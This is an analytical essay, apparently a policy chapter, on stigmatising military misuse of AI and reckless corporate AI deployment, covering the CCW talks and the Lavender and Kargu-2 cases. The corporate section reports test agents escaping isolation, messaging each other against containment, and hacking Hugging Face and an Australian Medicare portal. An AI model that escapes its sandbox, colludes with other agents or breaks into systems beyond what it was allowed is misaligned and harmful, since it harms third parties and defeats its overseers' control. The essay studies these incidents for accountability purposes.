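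The formula treats the probabilities as fixed, but an attacker can change them. Hussain's bomb was an attempt to make tracing less likely, and the more condemnation hurts attackers, the more reason others have to do the same. The probabilities also depend on the victims, if Tezcür and Horschig are right, and how much condemnation hurts an attacker depends on the critic, as Terman argues. Findings can also come too late, as with Kafr Zeita, where Assad's government faced no consequences because it had fallen before the investigators finished. The formula also omits backlash, the harm done by a false accusation, and the benefit that the attacker expects from the attack.

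The formula's largest omission is condemnation of an act when nobody has identified who did it. It assigns no penalty to an attack that investigators cannot trace, but governments often condemn such attacks. The European Union, for instance, condemns the use of chemical weapons "by anyone" and under any circumstances (EEAS's *Syria* (2026)). Finnemore and Hollis count this as an accusation without attribution, although Eichensehr objects that an accusation has to accuse someone. Whatever the term, governments that condemn an untraced attack tell onlookers that it was wrong, and they can create pressure for an investigation.

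Suppose that condemning an unknown attacker does that attacker 10 units of harm, because it leads to closer inspection or a stricter rule. For the AI-assisted strike, this adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.05 to the original 4.5, almost doubling the total. The second 0.9 is the chance that nobody traces the strike. For the cluster munition, it adds only 1.26 to 50.4. Condemnation without a named culprit could therefore matter most for the acts that are hardest to trace, if it harms the attacker at all. The resolutions that asked both Iran and Iraq to respect the Geneva Protocol seem to have done Iraq very little harm.

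## Whether misuse of AI in war can be stigmatised

Investigators can recognise a cluster munition from its remnants, but they cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether the drone or its pilot chose the target. Autonomy depends on software, and operators of some weapons can turn it on or off between attacks. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks. Decision-support software is even harder to trace because it may run in an office far from the attack site.

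Anyone who wants to condemn a misuse of AI in war has to answer three questions that barely arise with a cluster bomb: whether the attacker used AI at all, whether the AI caused the wrongful harm or the same people would have died without it, and who is responsible for the result. Evidence on one question may be useless for another. For example, a leaked manual could prove that an army has targeting software without showing that the software picked a particular house.

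An accuser can sometimes answer the last question without the other two, since a commander who orders an unlawful strike is responsible for it whether or not software proposed the target. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, says that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Governments disagree about whether this is enough. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that, according to Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, some want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability. Such a gap could arise if a commander reasonably trusted the system, the operator followed the procedure, and the developer knew nothing about the attack.

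### Libya, Gaza and Iran

The best-known allegation about an autonomous weapon comes from Libya. In 2020, forces of the Tripoli government pursued the retreating convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021, the panel of experts that monitors the UN arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, it could attack without a data link to an operator.

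There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but the panel did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in or identify anyone a drone had killed on its own. Many news reports still presented the episode as perhaps the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's finding of wrongdoing concerned the delivery of the drones, which broke the arms embargo just as a shipment of rifles would have, so it did nothing to stigmatise autonomy.

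In Gaza, the dispute is about AI systems that help people choose targets. The Israeli military said in late 2023 that it used a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the magazine +972, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described another system, Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and was wrong in about a tenth of cases, and that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target. If those figures are right, the system marked some 3,700 people wrongly, and at 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about five 40-hour weeks.

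The military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore accept that some software was involved, but they disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked its output. Outsiders can hardly settle that disagreement without the military's records.

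It is even harder to show that the software caused the harm. The same officers said that commanders had accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill one low-ranking militant. People set that limit, and bystanders would have died under it even if every name on the list had been correct. The software may also have contributed by supplying far more targets than analysts could have found by hand. But someone who makes this argument is mainly condemning the scale of the bombing, which many governments did without mentioning AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did single out AI, saying that he was deeply troubled by the reports and that nobody should leave life-and-death decisions affecting whole families to algorithms.

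The allegations about Iran are the least specific. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that the American military was relying on AI as a key tool to speed up its operations there. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, cites this report in linking American military AI to serious harm to civilians. The briefing does not identify a strike or describe what the software did. Working faster is not itself unlawful. To support an accusation, someone would have to show that software proposed a particular target, that the target was wrong, and that a slower process would probably have caught the mistake. An out-of-date target list, for example, can mislead a human analyst as easily as software.

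The United States has had a general policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The policy does not specify how long that judgement should take, and it covers weapons, so software that only compiles a target list can fall outside it.

The Turkish manufacturer and the Israeli military both responded to accusations by saying that a human decides whom to kill. Neither argued that a machine may make that choice. This is modest evidence that a norm of human control exists, because both had other reasons to respond as they did. The manufacturer wants customers to believe that they control its drones, and the military has legal reasons to say that its analysts do their job. The claim is also very easy to make because hardly anyone outside these organisations can check it.

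Critics who condemn only the deaths attach no stigma to the use of AI. But if they condemn the AI, they may help the people who used it, since a commander would often rather answer for a faulty program than for an order. Critics are probably safest accusing named people of relying on a system they had no good reason to trust, which requires evidence of what those people knew and what they checked.

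### Blinding lasers and the case for acting early

Supporters of a stigma on autonomous weapons can point to a ban that came before the weapon had many victims. In October 1995 the members of the CCW, the framework treaty on conventional weapons, adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Several countries had been developing such weapons and a Chinese company had offered one for sale, but no army had used them widely. The United States had resisted a ban but accepted one that autumn.

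Military powers can therefore agree by consensus to give up a weapon before it spreads. Campaigners did not have to wait for a catastrophe, because anyone can imagine going blind. The protocol bans only lasers designed to blind, so governments could accept it and keep the ones they valued most. Lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs remained legal, even if they might blind somebody by accident.

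The precedent is better evidence that early revulsion works than that condemning violations does, since there have been very few violations to condemn. It also suggests that timing matters, because if autonomous weapons become ordinary equipment, their owners will have doctrine, budgets and jobs to defend. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that waiting could let technology overtake the diplomats.

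Advocates already use the language of taboo. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and appealed for rules, as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. This directs the stigma at some autonomous weapons rather than all of them, and the distinction fits what accused parties already say about human control.

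### Where the landmine analogy fails

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer doubted that the campaign against autonomous weapons could repeat the successes of those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that its strategy followed those models too closely. Landmines are distinct objects, and campaigners could show the people they had maimed, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, from a drone to a warship's air defences.

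The other large difference is military value. Many armies could manage without landmines, particularly if they had other ways to defend their positions. But autonomous drones can keep attacking after an enemy jams their radio links, they can react faster than human operators, and one soldier can launch many of them. A government that expects its enemy to have them will be reluctant to go without. This is the threat mechanism that Carnegie and Carson describe, and it could operate before anyone has proved a violation.

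Russia goes further and argues that the weapons are good for civilians. In September 2026 its delegate said he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of attacks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. No government said anything like this about sarin. Russia could be right, since a precise machine that never panics might hit fewer bystanders than a frightened conscript. But that depends on how the machine performs in real fighting, and Russia has given outsiders few ways to check this.

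Definitions cause further trouble, as the experts found when they tried to write one. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded their understanding of it shortly before they adopted their report. The definition depended on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers had intended. The group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose, the approach that had kept the laser ban narrow. Mr in den Bosch also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". It applies when officers themselves identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, but not when they send the weapon to find tanks in general and the weapon selects which ones to hit.

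The focus on capability gives accusers some help, because an engineer who takes apart a captured drone may be able to establish what it could do, even if nobody can tell what it did in the last minute of its flight. But the text does not forbid every weapon that meets the definition. Proving capability would only show that the rules on human control apply, and the accuser would still have to show that the user broke them.

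The Gaza and Iran allegations fall largely outside the talks because they concern decision support, not autonomous weapons. The experts' draft of December 2025 asked states to prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, but only among people using autonomous weapons. A treaty on these weapons might therefore not cover an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds. It might even encourage armies to keep a person approving targets just for appearances.

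The ICRC tried to recover part of the landmine analogy in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, almost the wording that defines an antipersonnel mine. It argued that such weapons could hardly avoid endangering civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also wanted to limit autonomous attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of ordinary passengers by the afternoon, and a weapon sent to hit it might not detect the change.

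Both proposals would make condemnation easier. If an autonomous weapon attacked a lone person in a field, critics would not need to argue about whether the software had weighed the risks properly. The experts' draft contained neither rule when the ICRC wrote, although earlier versions had included the one limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

### What the public objects to

Polls consistently find majorities against autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent were opposed and 26 percent in favour. An Ipsos survey in 28 countries around the end of 2020 found 61 percent opposed. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that an October 2026 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found 94 percent of British respondents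 in favour of an international treaty to control AI weapons. The surveys asked different questions, and people who want to control a weapon may also be willing to use it, so the last figure does not mean that opposition has grown by half.

Experiments are more useful here because they test whether changing one feature of the situation changes people's opinions. Michael Horowitz ran two with American respondents for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People also became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops. So publicity about a rival's autonomous weapons could increase demand for them at home, as Carnegie and Carson would expect.

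Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka examined why people oppose autonomous weapons in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample. They tested whether opposition stemmed from the risk of accidents, the difficulty of assigning responsibility, or the idea that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Opinions depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. There was limited evidence that concern for dignity mattered.

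This result is awkward for campaigners. Rosert and Sauer had advised them to put dignity first because engineers may one day reduce the errors, which would answer any objection based on them. If the public cares mainly about errors, the most popular argument is also the one most likely to go out of date. An argument from dignity would last longer but seems to persuade fewer people, at least in the United States.

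The public appears less confused about who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions than some lawyers fear. In a survey experiment for *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh found that people still blamed political and military leaders when an autonomous weapon was used, and also blamed its designers and programmers. If that holds outside a survey, leaders cannot easily escape condemnation by blaming the machine. But Walsh's respondents knew from the start that the weapon was autonomous, whereas people judging a real attack may never find out.

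The experiments measured attitudes to the weapons, so they don't establish what would happen after a real violation. A government may ignore such attitudes for years if its voters have more pressing concerns. The experiments do suggest that opposition to autonomous weapons is still too conditional to be called a taboo, since people with a taboo against poison gas would probably still oppose it after learning that the enemy's gas was accurate.

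### The 2026 talks

After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted their report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, though the session ran past midnight. According to in den Bosch, the report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, requires control and human judgement, and sets out measures on risk, responsibility and accountability. Russia, China and the United Kingdom welcomed it.

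The agreement between rivals on human control has some value, because anyone who later accuses a government of letting a machine decide can cite a text to which that government did not object. The text is the start of a written norm, which Finnemore and Sikkink thought makes violations easier to identify.

However, the agreement was weaker than it looked. Russia called human control important but said that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. The delegate of Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, said that the report created no new legal obligations, that human judgement did not mean constant direct control, and that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. If a government reserves the right to define human control, others can hardly ever show that it failed to exercise it.

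On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Five voted against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained, Løvold reports. India did not vote against it, although *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Lex International, the Geneva philanthropic group that publishes Løvold's newsletter, had named India as a key opponent of negotiations.

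Support looks smaller when the commitment is more definite. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the number ready to move to negotiations in September at 76. Seventy of those belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus. The 163 votes are evidence of a shared preference, but only weak evidence of how many governments would criticise an ally for using the weapons.

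The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had asked for formal negotiations on a binding instrument, with a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a slower schedule, with 15 negotiating days a year and a draft protocol by 2028. Both plans were for a protocol, which would be binding.

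The delegates talked into the early hours of 21 November and agreed to less. A group of experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal status, A News reported. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the *Guardian*, reported that Russia had obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks.

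The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing, and it could turn out to be right after the two years. But the new mandate is somewhat stronger than the old one, which only required the experts to formulate elements of an instrument.

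LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would allow one, although it is fighting a war in which autonomous weapons have reportedly appeared. Realists would expect a country in that situation to oppose any limit. Perhaps Ukraine wants rules that would not restrict its own drones, or perhaps agreeing carried little risk while Russia was blocking the protocol anyway.

Nakamitsu was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention, at a time when wars and civilian casualties were increasing. A body that cannot discuss compliance with its existing rules is unlikely to condemn anyone for breaking a new one. If the two years end in failure, supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors, as states did in the Oslo Process on cluster munitions. In den Bosch acknowledged in March that some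 might. The convention also has a little-used procedure, noted by Stop Killer Robots, that requires the UN to convene a negotiating conference open to all states if a majority of the parties agree. A few governments could then no longer prevent talks, though they could still refuse to join any resulting agreement.

### What happened to traceability

The word "traceable" matters more for condemnation than most others in the experts' drafts. Here, a weapon is traceable if people can later reconstruct how it came to identify, select and attack a target. If they can't, even an honest army may be unable to tell an investigator whether the AI caused the harm.

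The December 2025 draft left out traceability. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at a January consultation asked for the return of language on traceability that the group had previously agreed. By July it was back in the draft report, where paragraph 39(c) required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC listed the paragraph among the parts that states had to keep. Mexico's delegate welcomed the terms as foundations for human control and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript.

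Human Rights Watch found that the adopted report does not mention any of the four. The report also lost its references to design, development and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria's delegate gave a similar account without naming anyone, saying that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Both want a treaty and may emphasise what they lost, but the July draft did contain the missing language.

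The deletion does not make it lawful to destroy evidence, and duties to investigate possible war crimes still apply. The December draft said that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war. The chair's account of the final report also mentions accountability. But an army can investigate in good faith and find nothing if its weapons kept no record of what they did.

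The objectors may have had technical reasons as well as a wish to avoid being caught. Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network classified one vehicle as a tank and another as a tractor, so a strict explainability requirement might have ruled out many systems. The technical argument is weaker against traceability, which a weapon could largely satisfy by storing its sensor images, its instructions and the time of each step.

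### Condemning conduct that can be checked

Accusers can seldom prove that AI caused a death, so they may do better to condemn failures that are easier to establish. After a disputed strike, they could ask the government to show who approved the target and on what basis, and condemn any failure to do so. They would not have to examine the software, and the government, which alone has the evidence, would have to explain the strike. The Oslo Process shifted the burden in a similar way by making governments prove that their submunitions were reliable.

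Possible targets for such condemnation differ in how easily outsiders can check them and how easily a government can pretend to comply.

| Conduct | What outsiders could check | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation of a disputed strike | Whether it opened an inquiry and published the findings | Hold an inquiry that clears everyone |
| No record of how the target was chosen | Whether a court or trusted third party has seen one | Plead secrecy, or write the record afterwards |
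| No limits on area, duration or number of attacks | Published rules and the pattern of strikes | Set limits too wide to matter |
| No real human judgement | Approval times and how many proposals officers reject | Make officers wait without checking anything |

Human judgement is the hardest of these to observe, but records would make it partly measurable. To take invented figures, suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and is wrong in 10 percent of cases. Officers who caught every mistake would reject about 100. Even careful officers would miss some, but officers who rejected only five were probably approving targets without checking them, whatever the army said about independent examination. An inspector could make this comparison without seeing any source code, which would meet one of Türkiye's objections.

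Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Records of how an army selects targets would be valuable to its enemy, and no government at war will publish them. A government could show them in confidence to judges, a parliamentary committee or an ally. Some governments would choose a committee that won't challenge them, as Sudan did when the designer of its chlorine bomb advised the inquiry into chemical weapons. Critics would then have to judge whether the people who saw the records were independent, but that is still easier than judging a targeting algorithm from the damage left by a strike.

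Condemnation could also punish the wrong states. An army that keeps full records and investigates its errors will produce more evidence against itself than one that keeps none. If critics condemn whatever they find in the records, other armies will learn to keep fewer records. To avoid this, critics would have to treat missing records as a violation at least as serious as an honestly documented mistake. Governments have not agreed to such a rule, so an accuser would be proposing it as well as applying it, as Finnemore and Hollis describe for cyber operations.

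A missing log is also hard to get angry about. Napalm became notorious because people could picture the burns, but few people will protest against poor record-keeping. Campaigners would have to connect the missing records to the harm caused by a strike, for instance by telling the story of one family and asking every week who had chosen their house. That might work for a single notorious attack, but it would be difficult to sustain for thousands.

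The most practical pressure may come from suppliers. The United States limited failure rates in the cluster munitions it exported, so duds in Yemen embarrassed Washington. A government that exports autonomous drones or targeting software could require buyers to keep records and hand them over after a disputed strike. A buyer that refused would breach its contract with a partner that can withhold spare parts and updates, which fits Terman's finding about whose criticism counts. Better tracing can also deter more than louder condemnation, as the calculation of a violation's expected penalty suggested. Such conditions would not reach countries that build their own systems, including the United States, Russia and Israel, which voted in October against negotiations.

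## Whether reckless AI deployment by companies can be stigmatised

Companies are easier to punish than governments. Courts can order them to hand over documents and pay fines, their customers and staff can leave, and they can't veto Security Council resolutions as some governments can. A company that tests or releases an AI system recklessly might therefore seem a better target for condemnation than an army that relies too heavily on targeting software.

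When a company deploys an AI system recklessly, it holds most of the evidence, because the logs (records of what the system did) are on its own computers. There is also no agreed line between recklessness and bad luck. A developer whose system does harm can nearly always claim to have taken reasonable care, and will sometimes be right, whereas someone who fires a cluster rocket into a town can hardly make that claim.

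### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Condemnation has worked before against a civilian who used a new technology recklessly. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. More than 120 Chinese scientists quickly signed a statement calling the experiment crazy. The organisers of an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, where he spoke that week, called his claim deeply disturbing and his procedure irresponsible.

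Most of the evidence came from He himself, who posted videos about the twins and presented his data at the summit, apparently expecting praise. Provincial investigators said in January 2019 that he had forged ethical review papers and evaded supervision, and his university dismissed him. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and convicted two colleagues, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

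Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting gene-edited embryos but carried no serious penalty. Since March 2021, doing so has been a crime there, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Internationally, Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing, and the World Health Organization published recommendations in 2021, but no treaty followed.

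Critics of He Jiankui had several advantages that critics of AI companies usually lack. He was a single person who had confessed, scientists had already agreed that nobody should create gene-edited babies yet, and no government thought it would fall behind a rival by forbidding it. But the outcry came too late to prevent the twins' births, because several scientists abroad who knew of He's plans did not make them public.

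### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

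OpenAI announced on 21 July that the intruders were its own AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could hack. Hugging Face, the victim, had already disclosed the intrusion, but it might have needed much longer to find out who was responsible if OpenAI had stayed silent.

The agents downloaded source code, but the damage to customers seems to have been small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

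OpenAI gave access to two outside nonprofits: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

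The outside investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined events from 26 June to 13 July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for limiting them to a single week, a stricter limit than the report's dates show. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them fuller records in mid-August, which METR says greatly strengthened the work. But the agreed dates left out May, when OpenAI's staff first saw warning signs, and those weeks matter most for deciding whether the company was reckless.

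Official pressure came more slowly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States, confirmed an industry-wide probe at the end of that month. Axios also reported that this probe began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have caused it.

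On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. The state's demands include court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

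The fine could be trivial. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. The court could also count violations in a way that makes the fine far larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than any fine. No court has ruled on the claims.

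OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta had reported smaller incidents. Supporters of condemnation have reason to dislike this reply, which resembles the Thai army's remark that the United States and Russia had not joined the cluster munition ban either. But OpenAI also said that it takes such behaviour seriously, and it did not claim a right to let its agents break into other companies. Judged by its words, the company accepts the norm and disputes only how much blame it deserves.

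### Recklessness or bad luck

A company can be reckless without malice, so Delangue's remark does not clear OpenAI. Whether OpenAI was reckless depends on what it could have known and what safeguards it had.

The strongest evidence against OpenAI is in its own report. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI conceded that with hindsight "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Early in July, the agents' activity caused an outage in OpenAI's internal systems. The models were running without the automatic checks that review and block risky actions in OpenAI's products.

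OpenAI can answer that it switched off those checks because the test was meant to measure what the models could do, and that it believed the test environment was isolated. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

After 26 May, though, OpenAI knew that its models could get out onto the internet. It may not have expected them to attack another company, but it could foresee some such harm from a model designed for hacking. "Reckless" is therefore a fair word for continuing similar tests without much stronger controls, though less clearly for the original design of the tests. The public knows little about what the staff did between late May and July, and learning more could change that judgement.

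A later incident suggests how a clearer norm might develop. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped again during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. Whether a run stopped after an escape is fairly easy to establish, and less open to argument than a company's culture. If critics kept condemning failures to stop the run, developers might come to accept automatic shutdown as a minimum requirement, as definite as the technical conditions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

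### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case began before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody outside OpenAI knew about it until September. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

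OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the breach did not come up. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff had recorded it, OpenAI sent an email to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only after nine days.

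Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month, saying no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He later called it "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have told those affected much sooner. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's staff had used AI to write part of the email, although Kwon had told the hearing that he didn't think so and would check.

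Much of the criticism concerned the delay. Outsiders could not easily judge how carefully OpenAI had supervised one agent among billions of runs, but anyone could see that a company should not wait a month to report a breach and then send the notice to a general inbox. A norm of prompt notice may therefore be easier to build than a norm of careful testing. The tabled documents also show Australian staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so the government also wanted to control the timing.

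Nobody has faced court over the breach. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked about this. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution.

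On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans a regulator that can impose "significant penalties" and arrange independent evaluation of models (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty, and the legislation is not due until 2027.

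In 2025 the government dropped a plan for ten mandatory rules on AI (Region, 2026), but in July 2026 it changed course and promised to legislate national standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates this change to two months before the government knew about the breach, so the outcry probably influenced what the law will contain, particularly on reporting and criminal liability, more than the decision to have one.

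### Intimate imagery

A scandal over sexual images led to a binding rule faster than either break-in did. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and sometimes children in photographs. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted many of the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that those who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, but within weeks X also restricted what the chatbot could produce.

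The images were easy to attribute because they appeared under Grok's own name. The victims could identify themselves, and nobody needed xAI's logs to see what had happened. Critics could argue about whether the user or the company was more to blame, but by imposing restrictions, X implicitly admitted that the company could have prevented at least some of the harm.

The European Union then banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material in a law meant mainly to relax its AI rules. The law took effect on 27 July and the ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators banned the practice that had caused public disgust while giving companies more time on almost everything else.

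This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's expectation that norms do best when innocent people suffer harm and the chain of causes is short. It also resembles the ban on blinding lasers, since the forbidden use is narrow and companies lose little by giving it up. The outcry does not fully explain the European ban, because campaigners had complained about "nudify" apps for years and the United States had made publishing such images a crime in May 2025. How much the ban restrains companies will depend on enforcement, and there is no record of that yet.

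### Promises and pauses

Most of the other responses to AI incidents in 2026 were voluntary. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Critics can still cite it when a signatory breaks it, as they cite declarations when governments break them.

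Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had already shown how fragile such promises are. In 2023 it pledged to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections.

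Lithuania reasoned similarly about cluster munitions, and Hiznay's reply applies here too. A promise to pause is most needed when competition is fierce, and that is when Anthropic now reserves the right to continue. In its defence, Anthropic did stop some work without the pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

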